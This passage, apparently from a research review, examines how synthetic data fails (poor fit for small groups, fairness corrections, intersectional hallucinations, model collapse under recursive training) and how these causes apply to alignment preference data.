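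These heart results need some caution, because the "original" records were themselves a synthetic release of British primary care data. Alattal and colleagues also used default settings for the neural generators, and tuning can greatly change their quality.

### Separating the causes

In a real table, a small group often has both fewer records and more complicated relationships between its columns, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes a generator fit the group poorly. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) separates them using artificial populations with six yes-or-no columns, one of which marks a person's group. The researchers could cut one group from half of the population to a tenth, make its relationships more complicated, or do both. They drew 40,000 records from each population and compared how well several generators reproduced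 the two groups.

Without privacy noise, every generator tested reproduced the smaller group less well. The group with more complex relationships also fared worse when the generator could represent the simpler group's relationships but not its own. The effects of size and complexity added up, and sometimes interacted. The generator AIM could represent both groups in principle, but when the more complex group was also small, it seemed to choose a structure that suited only the majority. Privacy noise had a separate effect, and at ε = 1 AIM reproduced the complex group less well even when the groups were equal in size.

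The team then used nearly 490,000 US census survey records, with about ten white people for every Black person. They measured error as the total variation distance, the share of synthetic records that would have to change to match the real frequencies, averaged over all pairs of columns. The table shows the results for AIM.

| Version of AIM | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
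| One model, no noise | 3.2% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| One model, ε = 1 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Separate models, no noise | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Separate models, ε = 1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 8.1% | 8.5% |

Without any privacy noise, the gap between Black and white people was about 8 percentage points. It shrank to 1.4 when the researchers trained a separate model for each group, so most of it came from fitting one model to everyone. With strong privacy, separate models hardly helped, because each had to estimate its statistics from fewer people under the same amount of noise. The first two rows don't show the effect of noise, however, because the noiseless AIM was the team's own variant and fitted every group worse than the private version did.

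A simpler generator, MST, keeps only a tree of relationships between pairs of columns. Its error for Black men was about 16% at every privacy level, including no privacy. When a model is too simple for a group, relaxing the privacy guarantee does not improve the fit.

A poor fit doesn't always lead to equally poor predictions. Andrey and colleagues trained models to predict income level and scored them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Training on AIM's noiseless data instead of real data lowered the AUC by 0.007 for white men and 0.013 for Black men. AIM's error was almost four times as large for Black men as for white men, but the drop in AUC was nearly twice as large and still small in absolute terms.

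The two measures can move in opposite directions. With GreedyBayes, a non-private relative of PrivBayes, training separate models cut one version's error for Black men from 11.2% to 3.9% but increased their loss in AUC from 0.061 to 0.083. The researchers suggest that the separate models missed some information that mattered more for predicting income.

### What fairness corrections can repair

An analyst who receives biased synthetic data can still try to correct the model trained on it. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight standard corrections on data from AIM, with ε from 0.05 to 20. Some changed the training data, some changed the training procedure, and some adjusted the finished model's predictions. They used four tables: two of census records, one of criminal defendants, and one of simulated people. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

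Across about 21,000 comparisons, the corrections reduced the gap between groups in positive predictions by an average of 9 percentage points. They reduced the gap in true positive rates, the share of positive cases that the model classifies correctly, by 12 points. But the gap in accuracy grew by 2 points on average and narrowed in only 40% of comparisons.

This pattern makes sense given how the corrections work. One of the best, reject option classification, switches some of the model's least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. This can equalise how often each group receives a positive prediction, but it can't restore what the generator never learned about the disadvantaged group.

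Adjusting the finished predictions gave the best balance between fairness and overall performance. In their main experiment, Angelozzi and Arcolezi calibrated these adjustments on real records, which a researcher with only synthetic data would lack. They repeated the experiment using synthetic records for calibration and reached the same conclusion. With MST, the corrections also reduced disparities, but performance stayed well below the level reached with real data, even at high ε.

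### Female husbands and missing countries

*The ontological politics of synthetic data* (Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson, 2025) shows both omission and invention in synthetic US census data. The study used several GANs, one of them designed to be fair, to make synthetic versions of records of American adults from 1990. The original data included people from 40 countries of origin, but one of the first synthetic versions had only 31. Very few people in the original data came from the nine missing countries. Rare occupations and levels of education also disappeared.

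The researchers attribute this partly to mode collapse and also point to assumptions built into the Synthetic Data Vault, a widely used software package. An early version described columns with a few standard curves, including a bell curve with its ends cut off, which removes extreme values before training begins. That may be reasonable for adult heights, but with incomes, a few extreme values can account for much of the total.

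Lee and colleagues could keep the rare cases by adjusting the GANs or using a diffusion model, but only because they knew which cases to look for. The synthetic data still contained combinations that made no sense. In a version made with CTGAN, 259 people were both female and husbands, compared with one in the original. Another 333 were single but also listed as a husband or wife. More than 100 of these were husbands who had never married and earned under $50,000, a combination not found in the original. The synthetic version also had no widowed women working in tech support, although the original did.

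The researchers call these errors intersectional hallucinations because they appear only when several columns are considered together. The same synthetic dataset reproduced the joint pattern of age, income and sex fairly well, so it might be suitable for studying income by age and sex, but not for studying widows' occupations. Lee and colleagues argue that no adjustment can remove all such errors, since synthetic data must differ somewhat from the original to protect anyone's privacy. They say someone has to decide which combinations matter for a given use and which can be wrong.

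### When 99% of records are invented

In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) tested on a much larger scale whether a dataset full of invented records, such as impossible people, is useless for prediction. They treated each of 12 real health datasets, including hospital discharges, births and intensive care records, as a complete population. The datasets ranged from about 31,000 to about 4 million records.

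For each dataset, they combined the columns needed for a prediction task with different selections of other columns, which gave 6,354 tables of varying complexity. They drew 10,000 training records from each table, trained seven kinds of generator on them, and produced ten synthetic datasets per generator. They counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if it had no exact match in the population after they grouped numerical values into ranges.

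The median share of hallucinated records was 99.1%, and the share rose with the complexity of the table. But it had almost no relationship with how well models trained on the synthetic data predicted outcomes for real patients. Pilgram and colleagues used two kinds of predictive model. With the first, more hallucinations went with worse predictions for only one of the seven generators, CTGAN. The estimated loss was 0.0002 in AUC for each percentage point of hallucinated records, or 0.02 if every record was hallucinated. With the second, there were effects for two generators, both even smaller.

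Prediction was often a good deal less accurate after training on synthetic data than on real data, but the share of hallucinated records did not explain the size of the loss. With the first kind of model, the median AUC for the California hospital data was 0.81 after training on real records and 0.67 after training on synthetic ones. For births in Ontario, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.91.

The evidence that hallucinations are unrelated to predictive performance is narrower than the size of the study suggests. In most of the datasets nearly every synthetic record was a hallucination, so Pilgram and colleagues could estimate the effect only for datasets where the share varied enough, which left about 20% of the trained generators. They also made tables more complex by adding columns that the prediction task did not need. An odd value in one of those columns turns a record into a hallucination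 but should do little harm to a model's predictions.

### When an invented record does harm

Lee and colleagues use the word "hallucination" differently from Pilgram and colleagues. Most of Lee and colleagues' examples from the census data contradict the meaning of the categories. Pilgram and colleagues count any combination of values absent from the population, including plausible ones that no real person happens to have.

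In a table with many columns, even a perfect generator would produce mostly records that match nobody in the population. Suppose a population of a million has 20 unrelated yes-or-no columns, each with even odds. There are about a million possible combinations, and a new record drawn from exactly the right distribution has a 39% chance of matching nobody. With 30 columns there are about a billion combinations, and the chance rises to 99.9%. A high rate of hallucination may therefore be due only to the number of columns.

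Whether an invented record does harm depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Let y be an outcome such as death, x the columns that help to predict it, and z all the other columns. A predictive model estimates P(y | x), the probability of y given x. If the generator reproduces the joint distribution of x and y, P(y | x) is correct however badly the generator fills in z. Even if a strange value in z makes every record new, a model that uses only x is unaffected.

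A generator can also distort a relationship without hallucinating any records. Suppose x records only whether a patient smokes, y records whether the patient has lung disease, and there are no other columns. All four combinations exist in any large population, so no synthetic record can be a hallucination under Pilgram and colleagues' definition. The generator could still produce the four in the wrong proportions and make smoking look harmless. CTGAN made this kind of error when it erased a treatment effect.

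Generators can also create relationships that don't exist in the real data. In one experiment, Ganev and colleagues balanced the data so that sex carried no information about income or length of hospital stay. At ε of 0.1 or below, PATE-GAN's synthetic data linked sex to the outcome anyway. A model trained on such data could learn to treat men and women differently with no basis in the real records.

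Pilgram and colleagues explain their result similarly, suggesting that most hallucinations come from columns unrelated to the outcome or from very rare values that will seldom appear in a model's later inputs. They also warn that other uses may be more sensitive to hallucinations. The details of individual records matter if researchers use synthetic patients as the comparison group in a clinical trial and match each treated patient to a similar synthetic one. And a doctor who finds a woman with prostate cancer in the table may reasonably stop trusting it, even if a predictive model trained on it would work.

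### Why column-by-column checks miss the damage

Checking columns one at a time can miss a lot, as it did with the diabetes data of Alattal and colleagues. CTGAN's synthetic version contained every category, covered the full range of every numeric column, and had category frequencies more than 80% similar to the real ones by the researchers' measure. Yet the AUC of a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, fell from 0.95 when trained on the real data to 0.50, no better than guessing, when trained on CTGAN's. A random forest trained on the variational autoencoder's data still reached 0.90, even though that data was missing an ethnic group.

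One of the fairness measures didn't reveal the failure either. Models trained on CTGAN's data were about equally accurate across ethnic groups, because they were about equally bad for all of them. The correlations between numerical columns did indicate a problem, since CTGAN's differed substantially from the real ones. But they were misleading for ranking the generators. By that measure, the variational autoencoder was twice as far from the real data as CTGAN, although the autoencoder's data were far better for prediction.

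Column frequencies leave most of a table undetermined. A table with ten yes-or-no columns has 1,024 possible combinations, whose probabilities must add up to one, so 1,023 numbers are free to vary. Checking the frequencies in each column fixes ten of these numbers, and checking every pair of columns fixes another 45, which leaves 968 undetermined.

*Beyond Marginals* (Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi, 2026) presents SynEval, evaluation software that compares real and synthetic data across pairs of columns. For example, it compares salaries within each department, which would expose a generator that gave engineers and administrators the same pay.

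Some errors that involve three columns remain even after this. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients, with 250 men and 250 women in each treatment group, and the drug helps men but harms women.

| Group of 250 patients | Deaths in the real data | Deaths in the synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Men, treated | 25 | 50 |
| Men, untreated | 75 | 50 |
| Women, treated | 75 | 50 |
| Women, untreated | 25 | 50 |

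The real and synthetic data both have 100 deaths among treated patients and 100 among untreated ones, and 100 among men and 100 among women. Every column and every pair of columns matches exactly. But in the synthetic data the drug has no effect on anyone, while in the real data it cuts men's risk of death by two thirds and triples women's.

Averaging can also hide errors. SynEval scores the mismatch in each category from 0 to 1 and accepts an average of up to 0.25. If nine departments score 0.1 and a tenth scores 1, the average is 0.19 and the data pass, even though the tenth department's salaries are completely wrong. Its test for rare categories requires only half of them to appear in the synthetic data, so a generator could omit half of the rare countries of origin and still pass.

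Checking more relationships between columns helps only up to a point. The standard version of the census data has 15 columns, which form 105 pairs, 455 groups of three and 1,365 groups of four. As the groups get larger, fewer real people share any one combination of values, until there are too few to compare. Lee and colleagues ask where such checking should stop and find no general answer. An analyst who knows how the data will be used can at least test the relationships that matter for that use.

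## Do synthetic data drift away from reality over time?

Synthetic data can drift away from reality in two ways. Any fixed release can age, because treatments, coding rules and diseases change while the data stay the same, but nobody seems to have measured this in synthetic health data. Synthetic data can also degrade through reuse, when someone trains a generator on synthetic data, trains another on its output, and so on. Researchers have studied reuse much more closely. The damage is worst when each new model is trained without any real data.

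### How a released dataset ages

No published study appears to have checked how well a synthetic health dataset matches patients from later years. *Measuring the gap* examines "synthetic-to-real drift" in clinical notes, but the term refers to the difference between a synthetic collection and a real one, not a change over time. The review *Synthetic data in rheumatology* raises the issue of change over time but does not measure it.

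Real health records change over time. *EHRtemporalVariability*, which presents software for finding such changes, describes shifts in care processes and protocols as intrinsic to medicine. They can be gradual, abrupt or seasonal. Suppose 10% of patients with some condition received a certain drug in 2020 and 40% receive it in 2026. A perfect synthetic copy of the 2020 records would still show 10%, and it would pass the usual tests of fidelity and utility because those compare it with real records from the same period.

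A real dataset from 2020 would be just as out of date. But an analyst with several years of real records can compare the years and see that prescribing is changing, and synthetic records may not allow this. *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation* tested a generator on three clinical datasets. The synthetic records preserved the timing of events within each patient's history, but they were unsuitable for studying patterns over time across the population.

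Replacing an old release with a new one also weakens the privacy guarantee. Under differential privacy, the ε values of successive releases add up for anyone whose record is in all of them. Five yearly releases at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 5 in total, so one person's record could make some outcome up to 148 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times for a single release.

Using old data to fill gaps can also build in outdated assumptions. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) gives the example of an employer with few women on its staff. The employer could generate extra records modelled on the women who succeeded there in the past, but those women may not be representative of the women who would succeed if hired today.

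One measurement from outside health care suggests how large the effect could be. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) evaluated an AI agent for Excel on an older test set and on a synthetic one designed to match current use. The agent's accuracy score was 4.29 on the older set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the older set made the agent look too accurate. Ageing may not explain the whole difference, because the older set may never have matched real use well.

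How much ageing matters depends on what people do with the data. *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* describes how outside researchers write their analysis code using Simulacrum, a synthetic version of England's cancer registry, and registry analysts then run the code on the real records. An old synthetic table does little harm in this arrangement as long as its columns and codes still match the registry's, because the final results come from real patients. The risk is greater for someone who trains a model on the old table and uses that model on today's patients.

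### Why a lost category cannot return

Training new generators on synthetic data can cause damage even if the world never changes. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, three of which show a rare disease. A generator learns the frequencies perfectly and draws 1,000 synthetic records, each with a 0.3% chance of showing the disease. A second generator learns only from those records, a third learns only from the second's output, and so on.

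The chance that the first synthetic dataset contains no cases is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. If that happens, the next generator learns a frequency of zero and can never produce the disease again. If a few cases survive, the next generator can still lose them, so the risk accumulates:

| Generations of synthetic data | Chance that the disease has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 4 | 33% |
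| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 76% |

The expected number of cases stays at three throughout. After ten generations the disease has disappeared in 60% of such chains, so the remaining 40% must average about seven cases each. The data therefore tend to end up with either no cases or too many. Eventually every record will be in the same category, because random sampling can't bring back a category once it has disappeared.

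Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tail, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Besides chance losses in sampling, they note that a model may be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure may not find the best fit. Either of these errors can distort the data even with unlimited samples.

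They tested this by training OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set, and the next generation trained on these continuations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity indicates how poorly a model predicts a text. The model trained on real articles scored 34, meaning that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely next tokens. Over nine generations without real data, perplexity rose by roughly 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

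### Clinical text and images after four generations

The most detailed medical evidence comes from He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They were concerned that AI-written notes enter patients' records and later become training data for medical AI. They trained an initial model on real data and used it to generate a synthetic dataset. For each of the next four generations, they started again from the original pretrained model and trained it only on the previous generation's output, so any decline had to come from the data and not from accumulated changes to one model.

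One experiment used 790 clinical notes from several specialties and GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

| Text | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 17 |
| Synthetic, generation 1 | 464 | 81 |
| Synthetic, generation 2 | 379 | 214 |
| Synthetic, generation 3 | 303 | 440 |
| Synthetic, generation 4 | 222 | 787 |

The first drop in medical terms may be partly due to the synthetic sets containing less text. He and colleagues' word counts imply about 447,000 words of real notes, but only 260,000 to 290,000 in each synthetic set. The amount of synthetic text hardly changed after that, so it can't explain the further fall from 464 terms to 222.

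The team also trained GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of the reports followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained.

Chance alone would not remove so much in four generations from a dataset of this size. The team's generation settings probably contributed. They used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. If a model has learned to give two words probabilities of 99% and 1%, this temperature reduces the rarer word to 0.14%. If the next model learns that frequency exactly and generates text at the same temperature, the word falls below 0.01%. The team also excluded the least likely words at each step. Both settings are common, but by design they make unlikely words rarer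 in every generation.

Another experiment tested whether real images could keep a model accurate. The model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays, and each generation was trained on the same X-rays, paired with the previous generation's reports. The share of distinct reports fell from 96% to 0.9%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of no acute findings despite a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The model's average detection rate for five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%.

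He and colleagues give some conflicting figures for this experiment. In one place they report that detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%, and in another that the model flagged it in 95% of all images. They also give both 55% and 70% for the fall in an overall safety score. These discrepancies are too small to explain the loss of variety, but they make the exact diagnostic figures less certain.

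Two doctors edited discharge summaries for 25 patients until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which model generation had written each one. Even for the model trained on real summaries, they had to change 57% of the text. That rose to 65% for the next generation and about 88% for the last two.

Generated X-ray images deteriorated as well. The share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, and the range of ages narrowed. Diagnostic classifiers trained on 5,000 synthetic images had an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures than classifiers trained on 5,000 real ones. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement.

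### When vocabulary grows but medical content shrinks

He and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2, on the records of glaucoma patients. Over the generations its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, which looks like the opposite of collapse, but much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant to medicine. Terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, and terms for procedures 62.9% less frequent.

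The model's size may not be the reason. The glaucoma records were also far fewer and more specialised than the X-ray reports, and the team used a setting that discourages the model from repeating words. That setting may have pushed the model toward irrelevant words. Shumailov and colleagues saw something similar without it, as later generations of their model mostly wrote more predictable text but also produced some passages that the original model would almost never have written. A hospital that monitored only vocabulary size would have concluded that the glaucoma records were becoming richer.

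A model's confidence in its own output can be just as misleading. In one experiment with X-ray reports, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own text, so it was almost certain of every next word. On real reports its perplexity was 211.5.

### Three attempts to prevent the decline

He and colleagues tested three remedies using GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports. The first mixed real reports into the training data of every generation. The second increased the number of synthetic reports, from 10,000 in the first generation to 25,000 in the fourth. The third combined mixing with a filter that kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. The table shows the results after four generations. The initial model had a perplexity of about 5.4.

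| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words written |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only, fixed amount | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing amount | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 75% real | 6.2 | – |

With 25% real data, the model could predict real reports almost as well as at the start, but its own reports used even fewer different words than those of the model with no real data. A model can therefore recover its ability to predict varied text and still write monotonous text. The filter more than doubled the number of different words to 93, but the original reports used thousands.

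Generating more synthetic reports did not help. He et al. conclude that it made the results worse, but the perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference between the two synthetic-only conditions could be due to chance. With more data, sampling is less likely to miss a rare case, but the additional text has the same bias toward common phrases.

Results for images were mixed. Using 25% real images did not reduce the error in the age distribution, but using 75% reduced it from 10.3 years to 7.6. The sex ratio came closest to the original with 50% real images. With 25% real images, the filter raised image quality nearly to the level reached with 50% real images and no filter. But *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding by Qiao and colleagues that selecting synthetic data, as a filter does, can speed up collapse if the selection is biased.

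### What changes when the real data are kept

In the experiments with no real data, each new dataset replaces the last one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unrealistic, because developers don't delete their old data whenever they train a new model. They compared replacing the data with accumulating it, where each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated.

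They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. When new stories replaced old ones, the error on held-back stories from the original collection rose with each generation. When stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The accumulating dataset was also larger, so the team ran a further test with purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size. Performance still declined, though more slowly. Keeping the original stories therefore mattered, and not just having more text. (The "original" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they stood in for real data only in the sense that they came first.)

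The mathematics is simplest for linear regression. Let E be the error of a model fitted to the original data. If every round replaces the data, each fit adds about as much error as the last, and after n rounds the total is nE. If data accumulate, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise has 1/i as much influence on the fit. Because the error is squared, round i adds at most E/i², and the total stays below

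E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = E × π²/6 ≈ 1.64E.

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its original size if new data replace the old, but at most 64% larger if new data are added to the old. If each round uses only synthetic data, and more than the round before, the error keeps rising, but only logarithmically.

Accumulation also keeps the three real cases of the rare disease in the training data permanently. Even if four rounds of 1,000 synthetic records contained no cases, three of the 5,000 records would still show the disease, and a later generator could produce it again. But its share would have fallen from 0.3% to 0.06%.

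Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar loss of detail in their experiments. When they accumulated generated images of faces, the images still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The error also rose slowly. A limit on the error doesn't make synthetic data harmless. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

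Theorists disagree about how much real data is enough. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors grow exponentially without sufficient real data, and proposes having models check their own output when real data is scarce. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that a single data point from outside may be enough. Tom's Guide points out in *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* that this result concerns statistical models much simpler than chatbots. One real record might stop a simple model from collapsing completely, but a record of pneumonia would not bring fractures back into data that had lost them.

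### A dispute partly about definitions

Researchers can look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some papers count any increase in error due to synthetic data, some count only an increase without limit, and others look for a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, or data unlike anything in the original. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) still found no generally accepted definition.

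Schaeffer and colleagues think future language models are unlikely to collapse catastrophically, because developers keep real data, add to it, and filter what they collect. In the simple resampling model, the time until only one category remains also grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Public text contains roughly a quadrillion tokens, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

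This is not very reassuring for someone interested in rare cases. In the example with 1,000 records, the disease had a one in three chance of disappearing within four generations, long before the data as a whole would have looked abnormal. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect models to lose some rare cases, and say it is unclear how many or how fast. Their forecast concerns models trained on enormous amounts of web text, so it doesn't settle what would happen with a hospital's few thousand records. Sanmi Koyejo co-authored both their paper and the accumulation study, so the two are not fully independent.

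### Training on less predictable words

*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) tried to slow collapse by changing which tokens a model learns from. Models tend to be especially confident about text they have generated themselves, so the method skips any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026).

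The experiment falls between replacement and accumulation. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, including text that was originally real, and the researchers added a new batch of real text. The real share fell from all of the data to about a sixth. After the last stage, a small Llama model trained with the new method averaged 55.5% on a set of language, reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 52.9% for ordinary training. For a Gemma model, the gain was only 0.8 points.

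The study's main claim is that models can tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. This figure comes from one test of how well the Llama model remembered facts from the first batch of text, where a score below 75% counted as failure. With ordinary training, the model failed between the first and second rounds of rewriting, and with the new method it failed after about three. The figure therefore measures how many rounds the model lasted, not what share of synthetic data is safe. The paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

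### Which results apply to which kind of training

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers allowed each new model to see.

| Experiments | Training data for each new model | Comparable situation |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiments of Shumailov and colleagues and He and colleagues | Only the previous model's output | A researcher has only a synthetic release, builds a generator from it, and passes on the output |
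| Their experiments with some real data | The previous model's output and a fixed share of real data | A hospital mixes its own records into every update |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | The original data and all earlier output | A developer keeps its original dataset and adds synthetic data to it |
| Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues | Rewritten old data and new real data | AI rewrites old records while people add new ones |

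Recipients of a privacy-driven release are in the weakest position because they can't add the real data back. If they train only one model on the release, they face the losses of a single generation, but the losses compound if they use it to build further generators. The hospital that made the release can avoid this compounding by fitting every new generator to its real records, which would also keep the release up to date.

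That option depends on the hospital knowing which of its records people wrote. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals already used generative AI in clinical work. Their experiments used no real notes after the initial model, whereas doctors in hospitals continue to write and correct notes, so the experiments are an accelerated version of what might happen in practice. The researchers recommend permanently labelling AI-generated text in patients' records so that hospitals can still identify human-written notes when they train the next model.

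## Which causes of failure also exist in alignment data?

Four of the five main causes of failure in synthetic health data also exist in alignment data. Model-written data can come from a narrow source, over-represent typical cases, go out of date, and make people too confident. The fifth cause, privacy noise, is rare in alignment data because developers seldom add it. Developers may be able to prevent some of the damage by using a very capable generator, checking its output and asking it for rare cases.

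### Where each cause can act

A preference record has three parts: the prompt x, the responses a and b, and the label. Its probability is

P(x) × P(a, b | x) × P(label | x, a, b).

People or models can supply each of the three parts. Errors in the prompts change which situations the model is trained on, and errors in the labels change what it learns to do in them. The table shows which of these parts each cause of failure in health data can affect.

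| Cause | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small source sample | Yes: few seed examples or fictional users | Yes: a few model families | Yes: often a single judge |
| Privacy noise | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Objective that favours common cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed snapshot | Yes: users' requests change | Yes: the trained model's own answers change | Yes: people's preferences change |
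| Treating synthetic records as observed | Yes, if they stand in for users' requests | Only if they stand in for people's writing or mistakes | Yes, if they stand in for people's judgments |

The lack of privacy noise helps less than one might expect, because generators can reproduce small groups poorly even without it.

### Narrow sources

A large dataset can still come from only a few sources. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a few model families dominate widely used open preference datasets. Reward models trained on those datasets are likely to favour those families' writing style, regardless of the quality of the answer.

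Model-written prompts can also be too tidy. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real queries from a Danish document-retrieval system with three model-written sets of the same size. Single-word queries made up 8.8% of the real set but at most 0.2% of any synthetic set. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences. People probably write to chatbots differently, so the gap between real and model-written prompts may be smaller there.

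*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that users sampled from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were not necessarily more diverse than the users in recent synthetic datasets. However, valid facts about users were harder to extract from the real conversations. Synthetic prompts may therefore be varied enough and still make the task look too easy.

### The pull towards typical answers

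Language models often give the same answer when many answers would be acceptable. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) described models' metaphors about time as forming just two clusters. A re-examination of that paper found many rarer metaphors as well, although most of these appeared only in responses that offered several options. Time was also among the least diverse of the 12 topics tested in the re-examination. Neither study collected human responses for comparison, so we don't know how much less varied the models' metaphors are than people's.

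*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people by measuring the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. On questions from three large surveys, three of the four models had typical rates between 1.6 and 2.9 times the human rate. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' answers were initially more varied than people's, and fine-tuning corrected that too. This kind of narrowing therefore shrinks as a model learns from more human answers.

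Preference training can cause a kind of narrowing that more data does not fix. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators favour responses a model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this adds α × log reference(y | x) to the reward. For responses that are otherwise equally good, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x)^(1 + α/β).

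If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so two answers that the reference model writes 80% and 20% of the time shift to 94% and 6%. Collecting more labels would only measure the annotators' bias more precisely.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked the open Olmo 3 models through several stages of training and found that a method's effect on output diversity depended on the data.

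### Old data and overconfident labels

A stored preference dataset reflects the requests and opinions of the time it was collected. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* notes that a user's past records may no longer reflect what that user wants. The responses in the stored pairs can also become outdated during training, as the model's own answers become less like them.

Overconfidence takes a different form in alignment data than in health research. Developers rarely use preference data to calculate confidence intervals, but they train models on labels that can overstate how widespread a preference is. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and an AI judge matches this by choosing A with 60% probability on each vote. If the judge votes 32 times, as in the pipeline described earlier, and a coin toss settles ties, A wins the majority vote about 87% of the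 time.

A reward model trained on many such pairs would predict that 87% of people prefer answers like A. With β = 1 and a reference policy that generates both kinds equally often, the optimal policy would generate answers like A 6.8 times as often as answers like B. If the labels matched people's preferences, it would generate them only 1.5 times as often.

Repeated votes make the judge's label more consistent, but they add no information about people. If the judge tends to choose the wrong label, repeated votes make that wrong label more consistent. Judges may also be least reliable where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was 0.43 on all responses but 0.28 on the most disputed ones.

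### Why alignment data may do better

Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, classify uses of synthetic data by the distribution the data should follow and by who can see the real data. People who use synthetic data for purposes other than privacy often have the real data too, unlike the recipients of a privacy-driven release, and may deliberately change the distribution. Alignment is usually closer to these other uses. Abdel-Azim and colleagues consider it fairly well established that synthetic data is useful in alignment.

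For responses, there may be no population to copy. If people often answer a medical question badly, a generator that answers it well has improved on them, but a measure of fidelity would count the improvement as an error. Prompts, however, can misrepresent how often users send each kind of request, and labels can misrepresent which answers people prefer.

The generator may also encode far more knowledge than the model it trains. Unlike a typical generator trained on hospital records, a language model can write about a disease missing from those records, because its training data included other text about the disease. It may still lack information about how often patients ask about the disease or how they phrase their questions.

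Developers can easily check some outputs by running a program against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, then discard the failures. A hospital can reject a synthetic patient record that is impossible, but it can't tell from one plausible record whether the whole table has the wrong treatment effect. For qualities such as tact or honesty, developers often have only another model to check outputs, and that model may share the generator's biases.

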